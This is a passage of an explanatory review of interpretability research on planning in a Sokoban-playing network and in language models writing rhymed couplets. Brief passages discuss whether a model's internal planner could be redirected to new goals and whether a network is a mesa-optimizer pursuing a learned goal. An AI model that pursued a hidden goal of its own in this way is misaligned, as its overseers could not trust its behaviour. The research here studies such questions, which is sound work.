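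Edits could also improve play. The network failed all 200 levels in a set built around the blocked-corridor trap unless it had extra time. Adding an arrow for the player's later step into the corridor, or for moving the near box out of the way, let it solve levels in this set without the extra time. The first edit is especially good evidence of planning because it specifies a later step and changes what the network does before that step.

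Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harsher test on about 24,000 positions from difficult levels, trying to make the network push a box in a direction it had not chosen. They succeeded 49.3% of the time. Many failures came when the new push would have left a box obviously stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted whether at least one of the three other directions worked without leaving a box obviously stuck. Editing the player's path had much less effect (20.7% by the same measure). The network seems to plan mainly for the boxes and fit the player's path to that plan.

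### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then found out how the DRC makes these routes. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that many can be read without a probe. For instance, a box-right channel has a high value on the squares from which the player will push a box to the right.

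They call these path channels and identified 59 of them, of which 20 store box moves, 10 store the player's moves and 29 combine several directions. When the researchers wiped what all 59 had carried over from the previous move, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. So the path channels hold most of the plan, though the other channels also help the network solve puzzles.

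Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover later ones. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. The later push is stored in a long-term channel until the earlier push is over, and then moves into a short-term channel.

A small example shows how a route forms. Say there is a box at A1, a target at C3 and a wall at B2, with open floor around these nine squares so that the player can get behind the box. Inside the block, the box has two routes, both four pushes long:

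| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | box: ↓ or → | → | ↓ |
| **2** | ↓ | wall | ↓ |
| **3** | → | → | target |

Each arrow stands for a high value in the channel for that direction. The first kernels respond to objects in the image. They raise the down and right channels at A1, where the box is. They also raise the right channel at B3 and the down channel at C2, where a push in that direction would put a box on the target.

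Plan extension kernels then lengthen the routes one square at a time. A box pushed down from A1 lands on A2, so a high down value at A1 raises the down value at A2. In the same way, a high right value at A1 raises the right value at B1. Other kernels extend routes backwards. A box must be on A3 before a push to the right can land it on B3, so right at B3 raises right at A3, and down at C2 raises down at C1. The two halves of each route now meet. Where the first route bends, turn kernels link down at A2 with right at A3. Turn kernels have smaller weights than the kernels for straight lines, so a route tends to turn only when it can't go straight.

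In a simplified form, if R and D are the right and down channels, i is the row and j is the column, each update does something like this:

new R(i, j) = s·R(i, j) + a·[R(i, j−1) + R(i, j+1)] + b·[D(i−1, j) + D(i, j+1)] − c·D(i, j)

The s term maintains the existing value. The a terms extend a straight route forwards and backwards, and the smaller b terms do the same around a bend. The c term makes the two directions compete on the same square. The real network has more channels, and gates that control how much of each update gets through, but the main idea is the same.

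The box at A1 can't go down and right at once, so each value lowers the other, and this competition determines which route the box takes. Suppose s is 1.5 and c is 0.5, and ignore the neighbouring squares. If down starts at 1.0 and right at 0.9, they become 1.05 and 0.85, then 1.15 and 0.75, then 1.35 and 0.55. The gap doubles with each update, and after two more updates right is below zero. These numbers are invented, but the researchers saw the same pattern in a real level with two equally good routes. The network settled on going down first, apparently because the down channel reinforces itself slightly more. When they cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

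If there is also a wall at B3, the route through A3 is a dead end. Walls produce negative values in the path channels. The kernel that would have passed a positive value back from B3 to A3 passes a negative one instead, which weakens the move right at A3, then the move down at A2, then the move down at A1. The move right at A1 is now stronger than the move down, so the box takes the other route. The same kernels can therefore build a route and erase it, so the network needs no separate machinery for backtracking.

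Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a 20×20 level in which a route growing back from the target ran into a wall. Normally, the negative values erased the failed stretch and a different turn replaced it. When they made the values at the wall positive, the network drew its route straight through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, taken from 512 levels, in which part of a plan had faded next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The second figure may be lower partly because negative values have other uses in the short-term channels, including in the competition between directions.

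Once a box has a route, other kernels copy the route into the player's channels, shifted by one square because the player has to stand behind the box. The last few channels pick out the player's next step.

The earlier study by the same group had tentatively concluded that the DRC does not search, because it found no sign that the network held several plans at once or compared them. The path channels show both, since two routes can be active together and the stronger one shuts down the other. The network therefore does search in the sense used here. The comparison is crude, though, because it is between activation strengths on a square, and the network doesn't seem to calculate how good each finished plan would be.

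The account does not explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change the chosen route. The researchers also could not label 21 of the 96 channels. But they found the same main parts in four more DRCs trained from different random starting weights, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run.

### What the planner could be redirected to do

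The experiments show that someone with access to the activations can change the network's route, but it is much less clear that they could change its goal. Bush's team counted an edit as a success only if the network went on to solve the level, so their tests never replaced the objective of getting boxes onto targets. Edits to difficult levels often failed when they would have trapped a box. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing partway through a poor plan, the network usually found a better one and followed it. They suspect that this is partly a fault of the method, since they changed the plan on one square and left contradictory information on the others. Still, a planner that keeps rebuilding its routes from the boxes and targets will tend to overwrite a plan that doesn't bring them together.

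The objective is set by the kernels that respond to target squares and start routes there. The level designer chooses where the targets go, so the planner already works for any goal of the form "put boxes on these squares". An experimenter who wanted a box somewhere else could draw a target there, or perhaps imitate the activations that a target produces. Nothing in the known mechanism would start a route for a different kind of goal, such as keeping the player as far from the boxes as possible.

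The weights also encode the rules of the game. The extension kernels encode that a push moves a box one square in the direction of the push, and other weights turn walls into negative values. These weights are not exactly the same ones that respond to targets, so the goal and the rules are separate to some degree. The wall experiment switched off one rule in one place, but the network then planned an impossible route because the game still had the wall. In a game where players could pull boxes, the kernels would have to link different squares, and the network would probably need retraining.

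Bush and colleagues tested the planner in situations that did not occur in training. It still planned routes from boxes to targets when there was no player to push the boxes. It also made plans for levels with five or six boxes, and when a new wall blocked a route mid-level, it planned another. When removing a wall opened a shortcut, it sometimes kept the old route. These results show flexibility, but only in pushing boxes to targets under the usual rules.

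The same is true of larger levels. The DRC's final stage works only on boards of the size it trained on, so Taufeeque's team replaced it with probes that read off the next move. The network then solved 64 of 484 levels that were both taller and wider than its training levels, compared with 221 of 486 that were no larger. It could solve a long zig-zag on a 15×15 board but not on a 16×16 one, however much time it had.

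The later study found that this happened because values in the path channels fade as a route gets longer, and training on small boards had never required them to travel far. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zags up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of the level used to study backtracking. Stronger scaling could make the values chaotic or trap the plan in a loop. The researchers therefore understood the mechanism well enough to extend its range. It works on larger boards because the same small kernels apply on every square, but generalizing to larger boards is different from being able to plan for a new purpose.

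Taufeeque and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about goals, that the DRC is a mesa-optimizer, a term from AI safety for a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. On their reading, the path channels act like a learned score for each push, and this score differs from the training reward. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, but the learned score does not seem to include that penalty. The fading on large boards comes instead from weights that training made only strong enough for short routes. The network usually takes the shorter route, but only because that route connects first.

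They showed this by loading two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both stopped two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route stopped three squares short, the network chose the shorter one. This is good evidence that the network's preference for short routes is a side effect of how routes grow. It also means there is no stored preference for short routes that an experimenter could turn down or replace. The experiments don't show that the DRC has a "goal" in the sense of a separate setting that the planner uses.

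Even within Sokoban, the network does not use a single planner. The same kernels plan for all four boxes, but the player's path has its own extension kernels. In tests by Bush's team, marking squares as "never" mattered more for redirecting the player than for redirecting a box, which suggests the two kinds of planning also work somewhat differently. In the terms used earlier, the boxes share components, while box planning and player planning share at most a template.

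Guez's team also got strong results with the DRC design in other games, including a maze game based on Pac-Man and a puzzle about keys and locked boxes. They trained a separate network for each game, so the results show that the design is versatile but do not show that one trained planner can switch between games. Guez and colleagues describe what the networks learned as approximate planning "tailored to the domain", and Bush's team also call the Sokoban algorithm domain-specific. That algorithm works from both ends of a plan, which suits a game where the boxes and targets are in plain view. In many other problems, it is unclear where a plan should start and finish.

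## How Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming verse has something close to a Sokoban target, which most text lacks. If the first line of a couplet ends in "grab it", the second has to end in a similar sound, so researchers know where a plan would finish and roughly what it would contain. They can look for that ending inside the model before it starts writing the second line.

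Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" followed by the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most probable token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The model could have improvised this line, writing most of it without regard to the rhyme and then finding a last word that both rhymes and makes sense. Or it could have planned the line, picking the last word first and then writing words that lead up to it. Improvising would fail if the model had already written "He washed it and then ate the whole", because English has no word for a carrot that rhymes with "grab it". But it can work well after "like a starving", since many animals could come next and only one has to rhyme.

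Anthropic's researchers set out to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku did not plan ahead, according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's summary for general readers. They expected to find two parallel paths to the last word of the line, one for making sense and one for rhyming.

### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

To find out how the model chose "rabbit", the team traced an attribution graph back from that word. The path starts at the end of the first line, where features active on the token "it" activate features for words with that rhyme. These activate features for particular words, including "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break. Several tokens later, on the word "starving", the "rabbit" features activate others that promote saying "rabbit", and the model outputs it. The graph also contains features for other parts of the sound, such as the "ab" in "grab", which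 probably explains why the candidates rhyme with "grab it" and not just with "it".

The team then tested this account by changing the model's features only at the line break, leaving the text up to "starving" unchanged. To suppress a feature, they usually set it to minus ten times its normal activation.

| Change at the line break | Probable endings after "like a starving" |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
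| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rhymes with it" | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% |
| Suppress "rhymes with it", activate "rhymes with ee" | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit", activate "green" | green 17%, gremlin green 14%, rat's green 10% |

When the researchers suppressed the rhyme features, the model still named animals that might be starving, but the names no longer rhymed. When they also activated features for the sound "ee", the model's top choice became "chimpanzee". The features at the line break therefore control the sound of the ending, while the words already written still restrict its meaning. When the researchers activated "green", the model sometimes first supplied a noun for "starving" to describe, as in "gremlin green" and "rat's green".

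The researchers repeated the "green" intervention at each token, and it worked only at the line break. The features for the planned words were also active only there. This counts against the simpler explanation that strongly activating "green" just makes the word more likely to appear soon afterwards. If that were all, steering at "starving" should have worked at least as well as steering at the line break.

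### Writing towards the ending

These tests concern only the last word, so they meet only the first of Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions, forward planning. To look for backward planning, Lindsey's team drew a second graph for the word "like". It contained the same "rabbit" features at the line break. These activated features that typically come just before comparisons such as "like a", which made "like" more probable. "Like" suits "rabbit" much better than the other candidate, "habit", because hunger can be compared to a starving rabbit but hardly to a starving habit.

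The researchers then suppressed "rabbit" at the line break and let the model continue from "His hunger was". It wrote "a powerful habit", dropping the whole comparison, as backward planning predicts. If the model were purely improvising, it should have written "like a starving" as before and only then chosen a different animal.

The researchers also had the model write the whole second line, 500 times for each intervention. Without any intervention, 34% of the lines ended in "habit", 34% in "it" and 22% in "rabbit". The model therefore has several candidate endings at the line break, and the first words it happens to write narrow them down. After "His hunger was like a starving", for example, the probability of "rabbit" rises to 81%.

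The switch from "rabbit" to "habit" in the table holds for lines that begin "His hunger was", but not for every line the model might write. In the whole-line results, suppressing "rabbit" cut its share of the endings from 22% to 2%, but the share of "habit" also fell, to 26%, and "it" rose to 44%.

Replacing the planned words had a larger effect. With "rabbit" and "habit" suppressed and "green" activated, 73% of the lines ended in "green", including "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green".

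To test whether this held beyond one couplet, the team took 25 random poems and activated the features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", which the model had originally followed with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "rabbit" activated, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", which makes sense but no longer rhymes. Another line listed as a success ends in "hare", so either the features encode the animal more than the spelling, or the 70% includes some near misses.

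As with Leela's alternative lines, it is unclear whether the network compares the two candidates. When the team suppressed "rabbit", the "habit" features stayed at 98% of their normal activation, so the model already had its second candidate before losing the first. In the Sokoban network, rival routes weaken each other. If "rabbit" and "habit" competed in the same way, suppressing "rabbit" would have raised "habit". But the team's method blocks some of the knock-on effects between features, so the steady activation can't rule out competition.

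### How much weight the graphs can bear

Lindsey's team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked features for the right words, or the model may not have planned. They could not tell which, so the study doesn't establish how often Haiku plans its rhymes. The method gave useful insight on only about a quarter of prompts, so the couplet is not a typical result.

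The transcoder reproduces Haiku's MLP outputs imperfectly, with an error that Ameisen and colleagues put at 21.7%. Each graph accounts for the difference with error nodes, which feed into later features but have no readable meaning or traceable cause. When the model refused a request for malware whose letters a user had scrambled, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. The rabbit graph is much more readable, though some of the reasons the model chose "rabbit" may still lie in its error nodes.

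A more awkward limitation is that the method holds attention fixed. The graph shows that information about "rabbit" travelled from the line break to "starving", but not why a head at "starving" attended to the line break. Ameisen's team illustrate the problem with a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after another "Aunt". Heads in the model attend to the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt", but the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the new one. For the couplet, the graph doesn't show how the model retrieves a stored plan at the right moment. Knowing this would be useful because the heads that retrieve plans could serve many tasks or only verse.

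The interventions are better evidence than the graph because they act on Haiku itself, but they are blunt. The researchers sorted related features into groups by hand, though before seeing the results, and changed each group as a whole. They typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. A transcoder feature never goes below zero in normal use, so setting it to minus ten times its usual value does more than remove it. Some of the changes in other features follow automatically from how the team ran the interventions, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

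Ameisen's team also tested more broadly how well graphs predict the effects of interventions. One feature's influence on another in the graph correlated fairly well (0.72) with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later. The broad outline of the rabbit circuit is therefore more trustworthy than any individual link in it.

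That outline holds up well. The model wrote sensible lines ending in "green" only when the researchers steered at one particular token. General damage to the activations might have spoiled the second line, but it would not have produced this result. The detailed tracing still comes from a single couplet in a single model. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the Haiku work as a qualitative study and proposes much simpler tests for the same behaviour.

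### An ordinary word as the goal

The features for planned words seem to be the model's ordinary features for those words. The "green" feature came from a different poem, and it is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. Haiku apparently represents a word it is going to write much as it represents a word it has just read, so the representation is shared, like the one for "accountant" in Qwen-3.

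Other tasks may not share the procedure that uses the representation. Some of that procedure is clearly specific to verse, since it starts from rhyme sounds and the graph for "like" includes features that are active towards the end of a rhyming line. Other parts look general, such as the features that are active before comparisons. A general planner would need the step in between, which goes from a planned ending to a suitable lead-up. Lindsey and colleagues report one other case of working backwards, in which the model starts from a suggested answer to a maths problem. They also find features shared across addition tasks and others shared across languages. But they list as an open question whether the model uses the same mechanisms to plan verse, paragraphs and code.

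In the LessWrong discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a reader asked whether the mechanism was specific to poetry. The reply was a guess that models plan this way much more generally, because it is useful in so many contexts. In Python, for instance, a programmer who labels a function with its return type has to do so before writing the body. This usefulness is a good reason to expect planning in other contexts, but a weak reason to expect a single planner, since training could just as well have produced a separate circuit for each need.

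Comparing the circuits directly would be hard with these tools, because transcoders tend to split one concept into many narrow features. Ameisen's team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Two tasks could therefore use the same mechanism and still have different features in their graphs, so Lindsey's team treat the amount of sharing they find as a lower bound.

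The "green" experiments bear more directly on the third premise of the risk argument, that the planning mechanism can work towards any goal it is given. The model wrote a line that led up to "green", although its own rhyme features had not supplied that word and it didn't rhyme. So the part of the circuit that writes the lead-up can work towards a replacement goal, at least when the goal is a word and the task is a line of verse. The Sokoban edits did not show this, because they changed the route but not the objective.

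A single word is a very small goal, though. Suppose a model had picked up a slight preference for some brand of drink. The preference might activate the brand's name at a line break, and the model would then write a line ending with it. Persuading someone by email to buy the drink would need a more complex plan. Lindsey and colleagues doubt that a fixed set of features could represent such plans, and they leave open how a model would represent them.

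## Rhyme planning in open-weight models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the rabbit experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic has not released its weights. In several studies, they have instead run versions of the rhyme test on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but the headline results conflict.

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism and report it in models with as few as one billion parameters, but Nainani and colleagues report that a two-billion-parameter model improvises its rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen find that Qwen-3 models carry the rhyme forward but do little to prepare for it. Ma and Rui find a working planning site at the line break in only one of 14 models. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) at first reported a planning site like Haiku's in two small models, but Jacopin issued a correction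 in July 2026.

Much of the conflict comes from where the researchers intervened. In one couplet from Maar's study, the first line is "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", and the model continues "And stood for years, enduring every trick". A researcher can change the activations at "brick", at the line break (where Anthropic's interventions on Haiku worked), or at "every", when the model has only the rhyme word left to choose. An intervention at "every" can change the rhyme, but it can't show that the model prepared for it, because the rest of the line is already written.

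| Study | Models | Method | Position tested | Forward: does the rhyme change? | Backward: does the line lead up to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Steering by mean difference | Last word of first line; line break | At the last word, in all models; at the line break, clearly only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B | Yes, above chance in all models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Steering with transcoder features | End of first line | About 40% of the time at 8B to 14B | Little sign of it |
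| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Probes and activation patching | Last word of first line; line break | At the last word, in most models; at the line break, only in Gemma-3-27B (63%) | Not tested |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Subtracting features | Each step of the second line | Only just before the rhyme word | No |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Suppressing one rhyme's features and adding another's | Every token of the prompt | Just before the rhyme word; the line break is inert | Not testable, since the line was already written |

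### Steering at the end of the first line

Maar's team used a simple form of steering that needs no transcoder. They chose ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night", and had a Claude model write 105 first lines for each. To steer a model from "tree" rhymes to "night" rhymes, they averaged its activations at one position over 85 lines of each kind and took the difference:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "night" lines − average for "tree" lines)

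They added this vector at a single token and layer while the model read one of the 20 remaining lines, then had the model write the second line 50 times. Adding the vector at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the right one. The clear exceptions were two of the models that were worst at rhyming, the versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B without instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions).

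Patching gave similar results. When Ma and Rui replaced the last word's activations in every layer, the rhyme switched in 59% of completions from a one-billion-parameter Llama, 76% from Qwen3-32B and 90% from Gemma-3-12B, but only 1% from the smallest Qwen model. Activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather had almost no effect in the two models they tried them on, so the switch depended on which word the activations came from.

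It is less clear that this is planning. The sound of "brick" is a property of a word already in the first line, so a model with no plan could write most of the second line and only then use that sound to select a rhyme. If a researcher steered the activations at "brick" toward "pain", such a model would rhyme with "pain", much as it would if someone had edited the prompt. Steering at the last word therefore shows that the model uses the rhyme sound, but not that it has selected an ending in advance. Haiku's "rabbit" features were different because they represented a word that did not appear in the first line.

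### The line break in Gemma

An effect at the line break is more informative, because the model has to move the rhyme there from somewhere else. Ma and Rui found such an effect in Gemma-3-27B. Patching the last word affected the rhyme in the early layers but largely stopped doing so around layer 30 of 62. Patching the line break began to affect the rhyme at about the same depth, and the effect peaked at 63% in layer 33. They call this change a handoff, in which later tokens stop depending on the rhyme word and start depending on a copy at the line break.

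They traced the copying to five attention heads, all in layers 28 and 30. They ran the model on the original couplet, replacing only the activation at the rhyme word with one from a different rhyme, and recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break. They then inserted those outputs into a second, otherwise normal run. The rhyme switched in 57% of completions, nearly as many as when they replaced everything at the line break. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads or with the MLPs had no effect.

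The estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across the pairs. But steering vectors on a larger set of prompts gave the same pattern, with success rates of 85% to 95% at the line break in layers 30 to 40.

Maar and colleagues independently found a strong line-break effect in Gemma 3 27B and also in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. The two studies therefore agree more than their summaries suggest. Maar's team also found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that is active on words rhyming with "night" and again at the line break after such a word. It is inactive at the end of the second line, when there is nothing left to rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the words but does not respond specially at the line break, which fits the failure of steering there.

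Even in Gemma, information about the rhyme can reach later tokens without passing through the line break. Maar's team prevented later tokens in Gemma 3 27B from attending to the last word, the line break or both. The model rhymed poorly only when they blocked both. When they blocked just one, it rhymed and prepared for the rhyme fairly well, though it prepared best with neither blocked.

Nobody has explained why only some models use the line break. Gemma treats a comma and the line break after it as two tokens, while Qwen and Llama merge them into one. A separate token for the line break may help, but it is not enough, because the smaller Gemma-3 models also have one and patching their line breaks had no effect.

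### How the rhyme reaches the end of the line

Anthropic's graphs of Haiku don't show why attention heads retrieve a plan at one moment and not another. Research on open-weight models partly explains this, though the process in those models is simpler than the one in Haiku.

Hanna and Ameisen drew attribution graphs for couplets that Qwen-3 models had completed with a correct rhyme. In the larger models, the second line usually begins with little sign of planning. Partway through, the model activates features that mark the approaching end of a line of verse. These cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, where other features mark that position. The heads bring the rhyme sound into the second line, where it stays active until the model writes a rhyming word. End-of-line features then cause the model to end the line.

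To test parts of this chain, the researchers strengthened the "near the end" features soon after the second line had begun, which made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens early. Sometimes a model kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Reversing the same features in these models cut rhyming to below 20% on couplets they had previously completed correctly. Stopping the five most affected heads from attending to the first line also reduced rhyming, but by less, so other heads probably contribute.

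Gemma 2 9B seems to retrieve the rhyme in a similar way. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line, but usually affect the output only towards its end. In four examples, they copied the heads' outputs from a steered run into an unsteered one at a point where the two versions of the line diverged, which reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering. Later MLP layers turn the rhyme information into preferences for particular words.

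Jacopin also looked for attention heads that carry the rhyme by measuring how much each head's attention shifted during an intervention on Gemma 2 2B. The same head in layer 21 shifted most with each of two transcoders. Each result comes from a single prompt, and a shift in attention doesn't show that the head controls the rhyme. In Llama 3.2 1B, the head with the largest shift varied by prompt.

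A model that retrieves the rhyme late has little opportunity to build the line around it. It could still prepare the last few words.

### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

The sharpest disagreement is over backward planning. Maar and colleagues report it in every model they tested, while Hanna and Ameisen find little of it in Qwen-3. Maar's team also tested Qwen-3, so a difference in models can't be the main reason, but the two teams used different tests.

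Maar and colleagues use a regeneration test. They remove the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then ask the same model to complete what remains. Without the first line, the model has no rhyme to match, so any preference for the original sound must come from the words that lead up to the gap. For example, when they steered the brick couplet towards "pain", the model's favoured continuation ended in "sun and rain". After "sun and", "rain" is an obvious choice even without the first line.

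The score is the share of completions that use the intended rhyme family. The baseline is how often words from the other nine families appeared by chance, and all 23 models scored above it. The preference for the new rhyme in steered lines was nearly as strong as the preference for the original rhyme in unsteered lines.

Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in the model's context but weakened the features for its rhyme sound and strengthened those for another. The model then wrote a second line. Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of up to 60%. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, by more than random variation would explain.

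The researchers then tested whether these changes made the new rhyme easier to reach. They removed the last word from both the steered line and the original one, and had the model fill each gap while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often there. It produced the rhyme about equally often in both lines, so the changes had apparently not helped.

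A line could easily pass Maar's test and fail Hanna and Ameisen's. Suppose the model has written "enduring sun and". With the first line removed, only those words make "rain" likely, so Maar's regeneration test detects the preparation. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, steering also supplies the "pain" sound. The model may then also be able to end "enduring every" with "strain", which hides the advantage of having written "sun and". Their test measures whether the preparation still makes a difference when the model already has strong information about the rhyme. This standard is demanding enough that the test could miss modest preparation.

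The regeneration test has the opposite weakness, since a rhyme may be likely for reasons other than planning. A first line that ends in "night" is often about darkness, and a second line on the same subject may be more likely to end in "light" or "bright" even if the model did not plan the rhyme. Steering vectors could also carry some of this subject matter. Averaging over many lines with different last words should reduce the problem, and comparing rhyme families controls for words that are common everywhere, but neither step completely separates sound from subject.

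Hanna and Ameisen also gave the steered lines to the model without steering, to see whether it would return to the original rhyme. It did so about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the original lines. They treat this difference as weak evidence that the steered lines set up a different rhyme, because they had selected couplets the model originally rhymed correctly, which almost guaranteed a score near 100% for the original lines.

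The two studies may be compatible, because the researchers' own graphs show features for a specific upcoming word in a minority of Qwen-3 couplets, usually in short phrases. For example, a "night" feature may be active before the model writes "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in ordinary prose, the model sometimes produced a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". But even in Qwen-3 14B, only about 10% of attempts gave a coherent sentence that contained the target word and led up to it.

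Preparing this way would raise a model's scores on the regeneration test even if it had not planned the whole line. The best-supported reading is that these models can prepare a phrase of a few words around a rhyme. The couplet results give much weaker support for the claim that they choose an ending at the start of the line and write towards it.

### Why simple steering seemed to fail

Jacopin tried six simple ways to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B, including steering with average differences and activation patching. None made the target word the model's top choice. The first version of the study concluded that only cross-layer transcoders, the type Anthropic used on Haiku, could reveal this kind of planning. Maar's results with plain steering seem to contradict that, but the two studies used very different tasks.

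Jacopin's tests counted as successes only if a specific target word became the most probable next word. The intervention came just before the rhyme, when the model had already written the rest of the line and strongly favoured some endings over others. In a typical case, the target trailed the most probable word by about 25 logits (the scores that the model turns into probabilities). Each extra logit multiplies a word's odds against a rival by about 2.7, so a gap of 25 is enormous. Patching lowered the top word's score by nearly 10 logits, a large effect, but other words gained instead of the target.

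Maar's team counted any word in the target rhyme family as a success and steered before the model began the second line, so the model could choose an ending to suit the new line or adjust the line to suit the ending. The team also reported each model's best combination of layer and position. These choices make success much easier. Jacopin acknowledges two of the problems in an appendix: looking only at the top choice hides large changes in probability, and none of the six methods suppressed the original rhyme. The corrected version limits its claim to the six methods tested.

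The transcoder method did succeed, but only at the end of the line. Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when Jacopin gave it a single line, but it rhymed 78% of the time after an example couplet with a different rhyme. Jacopin therefore began the prompts with a couplet, followed by a line ending in "about" and another that broke off after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for the "about" sound and added a feature for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 5 in 100 million at every position except the last, where it rose to 46%.

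Jacopin's spike appeared immediately before the next word, where a feature that simply promotes "around" should work best, while the Haiku effect appeared only at the line break. The study originally presented its spike as a reproduction of the Haiku result. The July 2026 correction acknowledges the difference, renames the "planning site" the "commitment site", and reports that the line break had no causal effect in further tests of these models.

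Most of the individual effects were also small. In 95 of the 136 combinations of prompt and target rhyme in the main set, the target word's probability was highest at the final token. But it reached 10% in only nine combinations and stayed below one in a million in 98. The method's average success therefore looks much less impressive than its best examples.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested the line break more thoroughly by intervening there and then letting small models write the whole second line. Across 444 pairs and 8,640 lines, the intervention did not move the rhyme towards the target. It almost completely determined the next token, but its effect faded before the end of the line. The same interventions did change the rhyme when applied just before the rhyme word. The study concludes that these models choose the rhyme as they produce it, though it could have missed a plan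 that its features did not capture.

In the small models that Ma and Rui patched, the line break was also inert, but changing the last word of the first line often changed the rhyme. The models kept the sound available without storing a plan between the two lines, so an inert line break doesn't mean that a model ignores the rhyme until the last moment.

### "Universal" planning and improvisation

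The same distinction settles much of the dispute between Maar and colleagues and Nainani and colleagues. Nainani's team gave the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B the "grab it" line that Anthropic had used, and the model replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The team then ran its planning test on each word using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break activations into features much as transcoders do.

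No features passed, and those for "habit" mattered only at the final step. The team identified two groups of features behind that step by hand, one responding to sounds such as "et" and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab". "Habit" fits both, so the model could have picked it at the end without preparation. The team's working hypothesis was therefore that the model improvised.

This is good evidence about one line, but it can't show that Gemma-2-2B never plans a rhyme. The test also looks for features that promote a specific word, so a model that represented only the required sound, and whose choice of a few earlier words was influenced by it, might count as improvising under this test but as planning under Maar's. Nainani's team also applied autoencoders trained on the base model to the instruction-tuned one, and only to its MLP outputs, so they could have missed relevant features.

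The "universal" finding is therefore fairly modest. In all of Maar's models, information about the rhyme sound affects the ending and, to some extent, the words before it. The study does not show that every model picks "rabbit" in advance, as Haiku did.

Maar's team also tried to steer towards particular words, intervening at the line break in a prompt that could end in either "light" or "night". This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, less than when they steered towards whole rhyme families. They suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge only in larger models. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two models and one prompt.

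### What changes with scale

Larger models rhyme more reliably, which makes it harder to tell whether they also plan more, because a model that seldom rhymes will score badly on any test of rhyme planning. Maar and colleagues found that all their planning measures correlated with rhyming ability. When they kept only prompts on which a model rhymed reliably, the measures agreed less with each other. Models that started preparing earlier did not necessarily rhyme better, and sometimes a model reached its rhyme word before the line had a natural place to stop.

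In larger models, steering changed the predictions at a greater share of positions in the second line, but the position where it first had an effect varied much less with model size. Instruction tuning also raised most scores.

In Qwen-3, the use of the rhyme sound develops before the ability to prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that preparation is hard to learn because a model needs a different way of leading up to each kind of ending. Ordinary training may also put little pressure on a model to prepare. The model predicts each word of an existing text from the correct earlier words, even where its own predictions were poor, so it never has to finish a line that its own words have made impossible to rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan when a model trains on its own output.

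The line-break results follow model size less closely. In the Gemma-3 family, probes at the line break recovered more information about the coming rhyme as models grew, but patching there had a causal effect only at 27 billion parameters. The effect does not depend on size alone, since Gemma 2 9B shows it and Llama-3.1-70B does not. Scale may help a model develop a planning site at the line break, but the model family clearly matters too.

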